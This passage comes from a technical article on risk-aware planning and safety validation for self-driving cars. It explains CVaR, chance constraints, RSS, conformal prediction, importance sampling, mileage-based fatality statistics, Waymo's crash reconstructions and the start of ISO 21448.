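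expected cost = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

Option A has an expected cost of 1 and option B has a cost of 2, so the car passes at normal speed. This choice is defensible if the numbers are right. Over a thousand such trucks, the total cost would be about 1,000 for option A and 2,000 for option B.

The second rule is a chance constraint, which sets a limit *δ* on the probability of failure:

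minimize expected cost, subject to P(failure) ≤ *δ*

*Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) defines failure as hitting an obstacle or leaving a region that the operator has specified. The planner often minimizes only time or fuel, because safety is handled by a constraint on the probability of failure. If that probability is limited to 0.01, the car can take option A and does so to save time, but a limit of 0.0001 rules option A out.

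The third rule uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction *α* of outcomes. If *C* is the cost:

CVaR = the minimum over *z* of *z* + (expected value of max(*C* − *z*, 0)) / *α*

The best *z* is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For option A and the worst 1%, *z* is 0, which gives 0 + 1/0.01 = 100. Averaging the worst 1% of outcomes directly gives the same number. Collisions are 0.1% of all outcomes, so they make up a tenth of the worst 1%. Each collision costs 1,000 and the other outcomes cost 0, so the average is 100. Option B always costs 2, so a planner using this rule chooses B.

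The table shows what each rule does with option A as the probability and the harm change.

| Probability and cost of a collision | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1% | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 1,000 | 1 (choose A) | 100 (choose B) | Allows A | Forbids A |
| 0.001 and 1,000,000 | 1,000 (choose B) | 100,000 (choose B) | Allows A | Forbids A |
| 0.00001 and 1,000 | 0.01 (choose A) | 1 (choose A) | Allows A | Allows A |
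| 0.00001 and 1,000,000 | 10 (choose B) | 1,000 (choose B) | Allows A | Allows A |

Raising the harm from a thousand to a million doesn't change either result of the chance constraint. The constraint also treats all probabilities below its limit the same, whether 0.009 or one in a billion. It is therefore an explicit threshold, much like Smith's rule for ignoring small risks, whereas the discount that comes from training is implicit. Unlike Smith's rule, the constraint adds up the probabilities of all the ways a plan can fail before comparing the total with the limit, so a planner can't ignore ten thousand small dangers by considering each one separately.

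*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a more extreme example of what a threshold can miss. One robot controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with the same probabilities. A rule based only on the lowest cost exceeded no more than 30% of the time ranks the second controller higher, because 1.99 is less than 2, while CVaR ranks the first higher.

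Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The family ranges from expected cost, which is CVaR over all outcomes, to the worst case, under which a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage".

CVaR at 1% also equals the highest expected cost possible if the true probability of any outcome could be up to 100 times the estimate. This is probably the best reason to use it for driving, where predictors may well underestimate rare events. In the truck example, the planner would slow down even if its estimate of the collision probability were up to 50 times too low. But if the predictor gives the pedestrian a probability of zero, multiplying by 100 makes no difference.

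### How small limits add up over a trip

A limit on risk means little without a period of time attached. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of a collision at each time step. Suppose that a planner takes ten steps a second on a 20-minute trip, or 12,000 steps, and that each step carries an independent risk of 0.0001. The probability of at least one collision is:

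1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 70%

A real trip would be much safer than this. Most steps carry almost no risk, and successive steps often involve the same hazard, so their risks are not independent. The car can also react as it learns more. But the per-step limit alone would not prevent such a result. To guarantee a limit of 0.0001 for the whole trip, the risk at each step could be only about 1 in 120 million.

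One solution is to limit the total risk over a longer period and divide that limit among the steps, allowing more risk where the road is narrow and less where it is open. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly derives each step's risk limit from a safety condition that covers several steps.

CVaR has the same problem. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to the cost of each step, which lets engineers add it to an existing planner without changing its algorithm. According to the paper, this approach can underestimate the risk of a whole path when high costs tend to occur together. Applying CVaR once to the total cost has a different drawback. Majumdar and Pavone describe a case in which the planner rejects a plan at the start, even though it would accept the plan one step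 later whatever happened during that step. They suggest reapplying the risk measure at every step to the remaining risk. This removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### What happens in driving tests

A planner that prepares for only one predicted future gains nothing by leaving a margin for error. In an obstacle-avoidance simulation from *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), such a planner chose a path right along the obstacles. Once the simulation included random disturbances, the vehicle hit something 94.1% of the time.

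In *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (2010), Blackmore, Ono and colleagues tested a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a crash, on a simulated vehicle with unreliable brakes. The vehicle starts 8 meters from its goal, and a wall stands 4 meters past the goal. Each second, the brakes have a 0.001 chance of failing permanently. With a limit of 0.01 for the whole drive, the planner accelerates hard and reaches the goal in 6 seconds, but the vehicle hits the wall if the brakes fail. The true probability of a crash is about 0.006. With a limit of one in a million, the vehicle takes 9 seconds and moves slowly enough that friction would stop it before the wall if the brakes failed.

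The looser limit therefore lets the planner accept a 0.6% chance of a crash to save three seconds. *RADIUS* (2023) found the same trade-off between risk and speed in 100 simulated left turns across two lanes of oncoming traffic. As the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.50, the car completed its turns faster.

The brake experiment also shows that a planner can exceed its risk limit without its own estimate showing it. The planner estimates risk from 100 randomly sampled futures, and there is about a 61% chance that none of them includes a brake failure in the first five seconds. When this happened with the limit set at one in a million, the planner drove aggressively, and the true probability of a crash was about 0.005, or 5,000 times the limit. Blackmore and colleagues fixed this with importance sampling, drawing more futures in which the brakes fail, which brought the crash probability to about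 one in a million. This worked because they knew that brakes can fail and how often.

Recent planners apply CVaR to the output of neural networks. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) predicts how well each candidate path from an end-to-end model would turn out in several possible futures. It ranks the paths by their average score, their average score in the worst futures, and how much the score varies. With 20 futures and a worst fraction of 10%, the second number is the average of the two lowest scores. A danger that occurs in one future in a thousand has a 2% chance of appearing among 20 random ones, so this method also depends on which futures the network generates.

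*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) replaces a chance constraint with a stricter one based on CVaR. If the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is within the safety limit, at most 1% of outcomes can be outside it. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR also rises with the severity of a violation. The calculation is differentiable, so errors in the final plan can be used to train the network that predicts the traffic.

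#### Sharing risk among road users

The rules so far determine how much risk to take but not who should bear it. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) calculate a separate risk for each road user, equal to the probability of a collision times the expected injury. The injury estimate runs from 0 to 1 and comes from US crash data. It depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is in a vehicle or is a pedestrian or cyclist.

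The planner first rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. Because this limit applies to probability times harm, raising the harm can change the verdict, unlike with an ordinary chance constraint. Among the remaining paths, the planner weighs comfort and travel time against four goals for risk:

- keep the average risk low;
- keep the differences between people's risks small;
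- keep the worst possible injury low, regardless of its probability;
- give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.

The last goal is the most open to dispute. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one fleeing an attacker, and that software has limited information to tell them apart.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, but the risk to other road users was significantly lower under the new one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Injuries in the simulated crashes gave weaker support for the new planner, since pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both, though there were few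 crashes to compare. The researchers left the responsibility goal out of the test because the other road users didn't react to the car.

The paper doesn't specify what the maximum acceptable risk should be. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

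#### Slowing down only when the data are thin

*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that becomes more cautious in unfamiliar situations. It uses several networks to predict how nearby vehicles will move, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. The networks tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations. For each of ten possible actions, including an emergency stop, the planner calculates the expected result under every network and keeps the worst. It then chooses the action whose worst result is best.

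The test used 300 versions of a left turn in the CARLA simulator, with 50 runs of each. Some versions appeared often in the training data and others never did. Zhou and colleagues compared their planner with an efficient one, which uses a single prediction network, and an always-cautious one, which avoids anywhere another vehicle could physically reach.

| Planner | Runs without a collision, long-tail cases | Speed, long-tail cases | Speed, typical cases |
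|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 93.97% | 4.6 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| Always cautious | 100% | 0.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Dynamically conservative | 100% | 1.6 m/s | 4.9 m/s |

With five networks, the new planner avoided every collision. It was almost as fast as the efficient planner in typical cases and slowed to about walking pace in long-tail cases. With two networks, 99.2% of all runs were collision-free. With 20, the average speed across all cases fell from about 4.0 to 3.2 m/s.

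This is good evidence that disagreement between networks can identify unfamiliar traffic. But Zhou and colleagues sorted the cases into typical and long-tail using the planner's own estimates, so the table doesn't directly compare common situations with rare ones. All the cases also involved ordinary vehicles at one intersection, so the test doesn't show how the planner would respond to a mattress or a fallen motorcyclist.

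### Worst-case assumptions instead of probabilities

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines what a careful driver must do and does not estimate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under its rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

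Each rule becomes a formula. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*f² / (2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* before responding and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

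Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is half a second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead if the assumptions hold.

Engineers can use RSS to supervise a learned policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the main driving software controls the car as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simpler backup controller takes over and carries out the required response, such as braking.

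The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the car ahead hits a stalled truck and stops almost instantly, its stopping distance is close to zero and the safe gap is about 65 meters instead of 40. A car following at 40 meters and braking at only 4 m/s² would hit it. Always planning for this would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the numbers.

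RSS therefore has a threshold too. It allows a driver to assume that certain behaviors won't happen, and it gives those behaviors no weight, however much harm they could cause. The advantage over a probability limit is that people can discuss, without a neural network's estimate, whether it is reasonable to expect braking at 8 m/s². The formula still requires detecting the car ahead and measuring its speed. As a safeguard, Mobileye proposes having at least two independent sensing systems capable of detecting any object.

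### Risk estimates from the same thin data

The main objection to planners that use probabilities is that the probabilities come from networks trained on too few rare examples, just like the policies they are meant to improve. If a predictor's training data has no example of a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road, its probability estimate for that event could be wrong by any factor.

Engineers can check whether estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. For an estimated risk of one in a million, even a million recorded moments may well contain no collision.

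Another approach is to plan for a range of probability distributions instead of relying on one. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a control method for obstacle avoidance, does this by adding a margin of *σ*/*ε* to a CVaR condition, where *σ* allows for the difference between the recorded samples and the true distribution, and *ε* is the tolerated risk. If the condition measures distance and *σ* is only 1 millimeter, the margin is 10 centimeters for a risk of 1%, but a kilometer for a risk of one in a million. A planner can therefore be robust to sparse data or tolerate only tiny risks, but if it does both, it may have no path that meets the condition.

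#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a safety margin, and its guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor. For the clearance between a car and other road users, a simple version works like this:

1. Run the predictor on *n* recorded scenes that were not part of its training data.
2. For each scene, subtract the actual clearance from the predicted clearance to get the error.
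3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Subtract this error from every future prediction.

With 999 scenes and an *α* of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 meters, a predicted clearance of 2 meters becomes 1.2 meters. There is then at least a 99% chance that the actual clearance in a new scene will be no smaller than the adjusted prediction.

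This holds only if the new scene is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of situations. A new city, a change in the weather, or other drivers responding to the car's new behavior can break this assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all scenes. If fallen motorcyclists appear in one scene in a million, the prediction could be wrong about every one of them and still be right 99% of the time. Engineers could ask for a failure rate of one in a million, but they would need at least 999,999 recorded scenes, and the largest error among them would set the margin.

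A planner that picks the path with the most predicted clearance tends to pick one whose clearance the predictor has overestimated, so margins based on randomly chosen paths would be too small. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates the complete pipeline against what other road users later did. It can also calculate clearance as a CVaR over many predicted futures, so the calibration starts from a more cautious estimate.

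Conformal prediction helps correct a predictor's common errors, but it gives little protection against the rarest ones unless developers can collect enough examples of a particular hazard to calibrate for it separately.

### When caution stops the car

The other main objection is that a planner may not move if it takes every small risk seriously. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. In dense traffic, the predicted positions of other road users spread out until they cover every path, and the planner stops because no path seems safe enough.

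Stopping is also risky, because a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. In the truck example, suppose that slowing down also has a 0.0005 chance of causing a crash with a cost of 1,000. Option B's CVaR over the worst 1% then rises from 2 to about 52, compared with 100 for option A, so option B loses about half of its advantage. A planner that leaves out this risk will brake too often.

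A planner can keep the car moving by tolerating some risk. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses chance constraints for this reason, instead of requiring the car to avoid every position that another vehicle has any probability of reaching. Planners also need a way to choose when every option breaks the rules. In that case, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores comfort and travel time and takes the path with the lowest risk cost.

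In many cases, a planner can respond better to a small risk by gathering more information. *Risk Assessment and Planning with Bidirectional Reachability for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a simulated car that creeps forward at an intersection to get a better view, then proceeds once it can see that the way is clear. At the end of the simulation, it was traveling 57.9% faster than a car using an earlier method. Its hardest braking was 27.5% gentler, and neither car had a collision.

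*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) applies a similar idea to uncertainty about what other drivers intend. It requires the CVaR of the safety margin to be at least:

*h* + *κ*(1/*β* − 1)

Here *h* is the basic margin, *κ* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *β* is the car's confidence about the other driver's intentions. If *κ* is half a meter, the extra margin is zero at full confidence, half a meter when *β* is 0.5, and 4.5 meters when *β* is 0.1. The car starts cautiously and can move more freely as the other driver's intentions become clear.

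This works when waiting or moving slowly produces new information. If the car faces an object that its networks can't interpret from any angle, it may stay where it is. Zhou and colleagues accept that their planner can get stuck this way, and argue that this is necessary when no faster action is reliably safe. They also assume that a sufficiently cautious planner can avoid a collision in every case they test. That assumption is reasonable at an intersection where the other vehicles start at no more than 20 km/h, but much less so on a freeway.

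## How can safety be measured in events that almost never happen?

The most direct measure of a driving policy's safety is deaths per mile on real roads. It covers every kind of hazard, including those nobody thought to test for. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive tens of millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. Simulation produces dangerous situations much faster, but estimating real-world safety from it depends on knowing how often those situations occur in real traffic.

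### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and that the true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The probability of such a clean record is:

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The 95% upper confidence bound on *r* is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

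*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2026 rate of 1.02 deaths, the distance rises to 294 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

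The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Many safe fleets would also fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers.

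| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can drive far enough to measure its rates of injuries and crashes. These rates are less useful for the long tail, because a policy that rarely scrapes a bumper could still drive into a fallen motorcyclist.

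### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that software updates may come weekly and that each one potentially invalidates earlier experience. Retraining can change a whole network at once, so a policy that gets better at avoiding strollers may get worse at something else. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly considers data from earlier versions of a machine-learning model probably unusable for a reliability claim, because engineers can't explain how the model works.

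Larger fleets only partly solve this. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, driving nonstop at 25 mph, would cover 275 million miles in under four months. But if each weekly software version had to be tested from scratch, it would have only 16.8 million miles. A week without a death would then give an upper bound on the fatality rate of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

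Discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict, since many software updates change little. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, then calculates the result using the least favorable starting probabilities that fit them.

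*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that minimum to 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and each further winter scenario adds less.

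The software is the same in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. After an update, the assessor would need good reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, but that would still be in doubt.

The evidence also has to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can stop the main driving software from carrying out a plan. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed four times, an assessor doesn't know how many failures were missed dangers. The paper shows that data this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be conservative. More detailed logs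 take work, because after the monitor brakes, someone has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't.

### Importance sampling

Testers can learn more from each simulated mile by making dangerous traffic more common and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a traffic situation *x* on real roads, and let *q*(*x*) be its probability in the test. Let *c* be 1 if the car crashes in a test run and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* runs:

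crash probability ≈ [*c*₁*p*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₁) + *c*₂*p*(*x*₂)/*q*(*x*₂) + … + *c*ₙ*p*(*x*ₙ)/*q*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those encounters and in no others. The true crash probability is then one in 100,000 per encounter, and 10,000 ordinary runs have a 90% chance of producing no crash.

Now suppose the car ahead brakes hard in half of the runs. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 include hard braking and about 500 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in 100,000. An equally precise estimate would take about 53 million ordinary runs.

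The method can fail in real traffic, which has far more than one variable. A run's weight is the product of its weights at every time step. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run's weight is almost 14,000, so a handful of runs can dominate the average.

#### Searching for dangerous highway traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving policies among five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained networks on videos of real highway traffic to imitate human drivers, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. Their search worked in rounds:

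1. Sample starting positions, speeds and driving styles for the other cars.
2. Run the simulations and find the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%.
3. Move the sampling probabilities toward those runs, weighting them by how likely they are in normal traffic, and repeat.

The search shifted toward scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The simulator also ran faster than real time and on many processors at once, so O'Kelly and colleagues estimated a total speedup over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor.

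One test compared 100,000 importance-sampled runs with 1.3 million ordinary ones. For the rarest events, the two estimates were about 20 and 12 per million, which agree within their wide margins of error. For events about a hundred times as common, the importance-sampled estimate was 19% too low, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The method saved a lot of computing but wasn't perfectly accurate even inside its own simulator.

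#### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) keeps the weights under control by leaving traffic natural almost all the time. A neural network determines when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. It is trained by reinforcement learning that rewards precise estimates of the crash rate.

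To train the network, Feng and colleagues apply Liu and Feng's theorem about rare events. They delete the uneventful moments from the training data and join the critical ones together. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

They measured speed by the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

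| Test | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
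| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan running open-source driving software reacted to virtual vehicles, so nobody was in danger when it "crashed".

The best check came from the 400-meter highway, where the researchers ran about 234 million ordinary simulations and 3.15 million accelerated ones. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the accelerated traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the impact speeds matched the ordinary results within the expected error. Because the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, the comparison of crash types is fairly rough. The track results have no such check, since nobody could drive a real car through 20 million ordinary tests.

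### What the traffic model leaves out

Agreement between accelerated and ordinary simulation shows that the weighting works, but not that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. If drivers brake hard twice as often as the model assumes, the crash estimate in the earlier example is half the true value, and running more simulations won't correct it.

Leaving a situation out of the simulator completely is worse. Suppose a mattress lies in the lane in one real encounter in 100,000, and the tested car always hits it. If crashes from all other causes occur in another one in 100,000, the true crash probability is two in 100,000. A simulator without mattresses will still put it at one in 100,000, and running more simulations will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

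Adding a mattress by hand doesn't help estimate the crash rate unless someone also estimates how often mattresses appear. If *p*(*x*) is set to zero, the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is also zero, so the crash adds nothing to the total. Developers can't include an adversarial scene in a crash rate without an estimate of its frequency, though they can still train on it.

Feng and colleagues model only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and they suggest collecting more data to add weather and other conditions. But data on rare behavior is scarce for testing, just as it is for training. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available recordings often contain only typical driving.

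Sarkar and Czarnecki describe drivers by how much they care about keeping their distance, avoiding a collision and making progress. In the basic version of their model, a driver chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(*λu*), where *u* is how well the action serves a goal. A large *λ* gives a driver who almost always picks the best action, zero gives one who chooses at random, and a negative value gives one who prefers the worst. The model can therefore produce a reckless cut-in that nobody recorded. In their test on cut-ins, sampling from it was about 10,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. But the probability of unrecorded behavior comes from the formula, and there are no data to check it against.

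Road testing doesn't depend on an accurate model of traffic, because real roads contain hazards such as mattresses and reckless drivers at their true frequencies. O'Kelly and colleagues call it "in some sense a gold standard", despite the danger to the public. They also argue that searching a model for dangerous traffic is useful even when the model is inaccurate, because the search can find failures for engineers to fix.

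### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Fixing failures as they turn up may improve safety very slowly. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

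Suppose that engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time it happens. If kind *i* occurs at a rate of *r*ᵢ per mile, the chance of not having met it after *n* miles is e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*), so the expected rate of remaining surprises is:

*r*₁e^(−*r*₁*n*) + *r*₂e^(−*r*₂*n*) + *r*₃e^(−*r*₃*n*) + …

The table gives the average distance between surprises.

| Miles driven so far | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
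|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| 100 million | 2.7 million miles | 1.001 million miles |
| 1 billion | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |
| 100 billion | Practically none left | 2.7 million miles |

After a billion miles, engineers have almost certainly fixed every problem in the car with 100 kinds of surprise. They have also fixed about 1,000 kinds in the other car, but that is only 1% of its total, so it is hardly any safer. Halving its rate of surprises would take 69 billion miles.

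Developers can get some idea of which car theirs resembles. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new kinds of event will occur. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. After a billion miles, the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise would have met about 990 of them exactly once. The method would therefore predict one new kind of surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is correct. The other car would probably have met no kind exactly once. The estimate depends on how people sort surprises into kinds, which is partly a matter of judgment.

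Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example assumes that each fix solves only one problem. Progress would be faster if a fix helped with similar surprises, or slower if fixes failed. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining doesn't always fix a known problem.

The argument is about how quickly a car improves, not how dangerous it is. If only one surprise in 1,000 were fatal, one surprise per million miles would mean 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate. Koopman accepts that developers don't have to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Koopman argues that until then, cars need to recognize when they can't handle a situation and ask a remote human for help.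 Recognizing this is difficult because neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Waymo's tests against an alert driver

Developers can also measure how well a car handles a fixed set of emergencies, without estimating how often they happen. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a program that does this for conflicts started by another road user. Waymo compares its system with a simulated human driver on the number of collisions and the number that cause injuries. The simulated driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and is a harder standard than the average driver because it is never drunk or distracted. Its response time is based on data from people who were watching the road, and depends on how gradually the danger develops. Waymo chooses the exact response time, which affects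 how hard the test is to pass.

Some of the emergencies came from real fatal crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains that the company collected every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and excluded those outside its cars' operating conditions. It reconstructed the remaining 72 and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so there were 91 simulations in total, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*.

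Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) report in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* that Waymo's software prevented every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. It did so without emergency maneuvers, as one would expect from a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights. When it replaced the other driver, who had to respond, it prevented 82% of crashes. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash, including all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist, except when another vehicle hit its car from behind.

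Waymo later compared its software with NIEON in 16 of the conflicts that required a response, leaving out those in which the car was struck from behind. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waymo notes that NIEON starts each conflict at the same speed and position as the company's software, so the comparison covers only the last-moment response. If Waymo's car had already slowed for a blind corner, NIEON started at that lower speed too.

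These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of cases. Even if the 20 pedestrian and cyclist cases were a random sample of such crashes, 20 successes out of 20 would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The reconstructions also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't include mistakes that software might make but a person never would, such as failing to recognize a pedestrian in plain view.

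## What do safety standards require for hazards nobody has listed?

No test program covers every hazard, so a developer has to decide that a car is safe enough despite the hazards its tests missed. Two standards describe how to justify that decision. ISO 21448 sets out a process for finding dangerous situations and judging the risk from those still undiscovered. UL 4600 lists the topics a developer's written safety argument has to address. Both are voluntary and neither sets a passing score, but governments have begun to write similar requirements into law.

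### When nothing is broken

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote ISO 21448 for cars that are dangerous even though every part works as designed. For example, a network running without a fault can misclassify a person as a shadow in a perfect camera image. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The 2022 text is the first full edition and is still current, although the British catalog entry, BSI's *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022), lists it as under review.

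The weakness may lie in the specification or in the system's performance. A specification is incomplete if it omits an uncommon road sign, for example. Uber's rule that pedestrians intend to cross only near a crosswalk would also be a specification weakness. A performance weakness is a technical limit, such as a short sensor range.

A triggering condition is the circumstance that makes the weakness cause dangerous behavior. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's perception was already inaccurate, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake.

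### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

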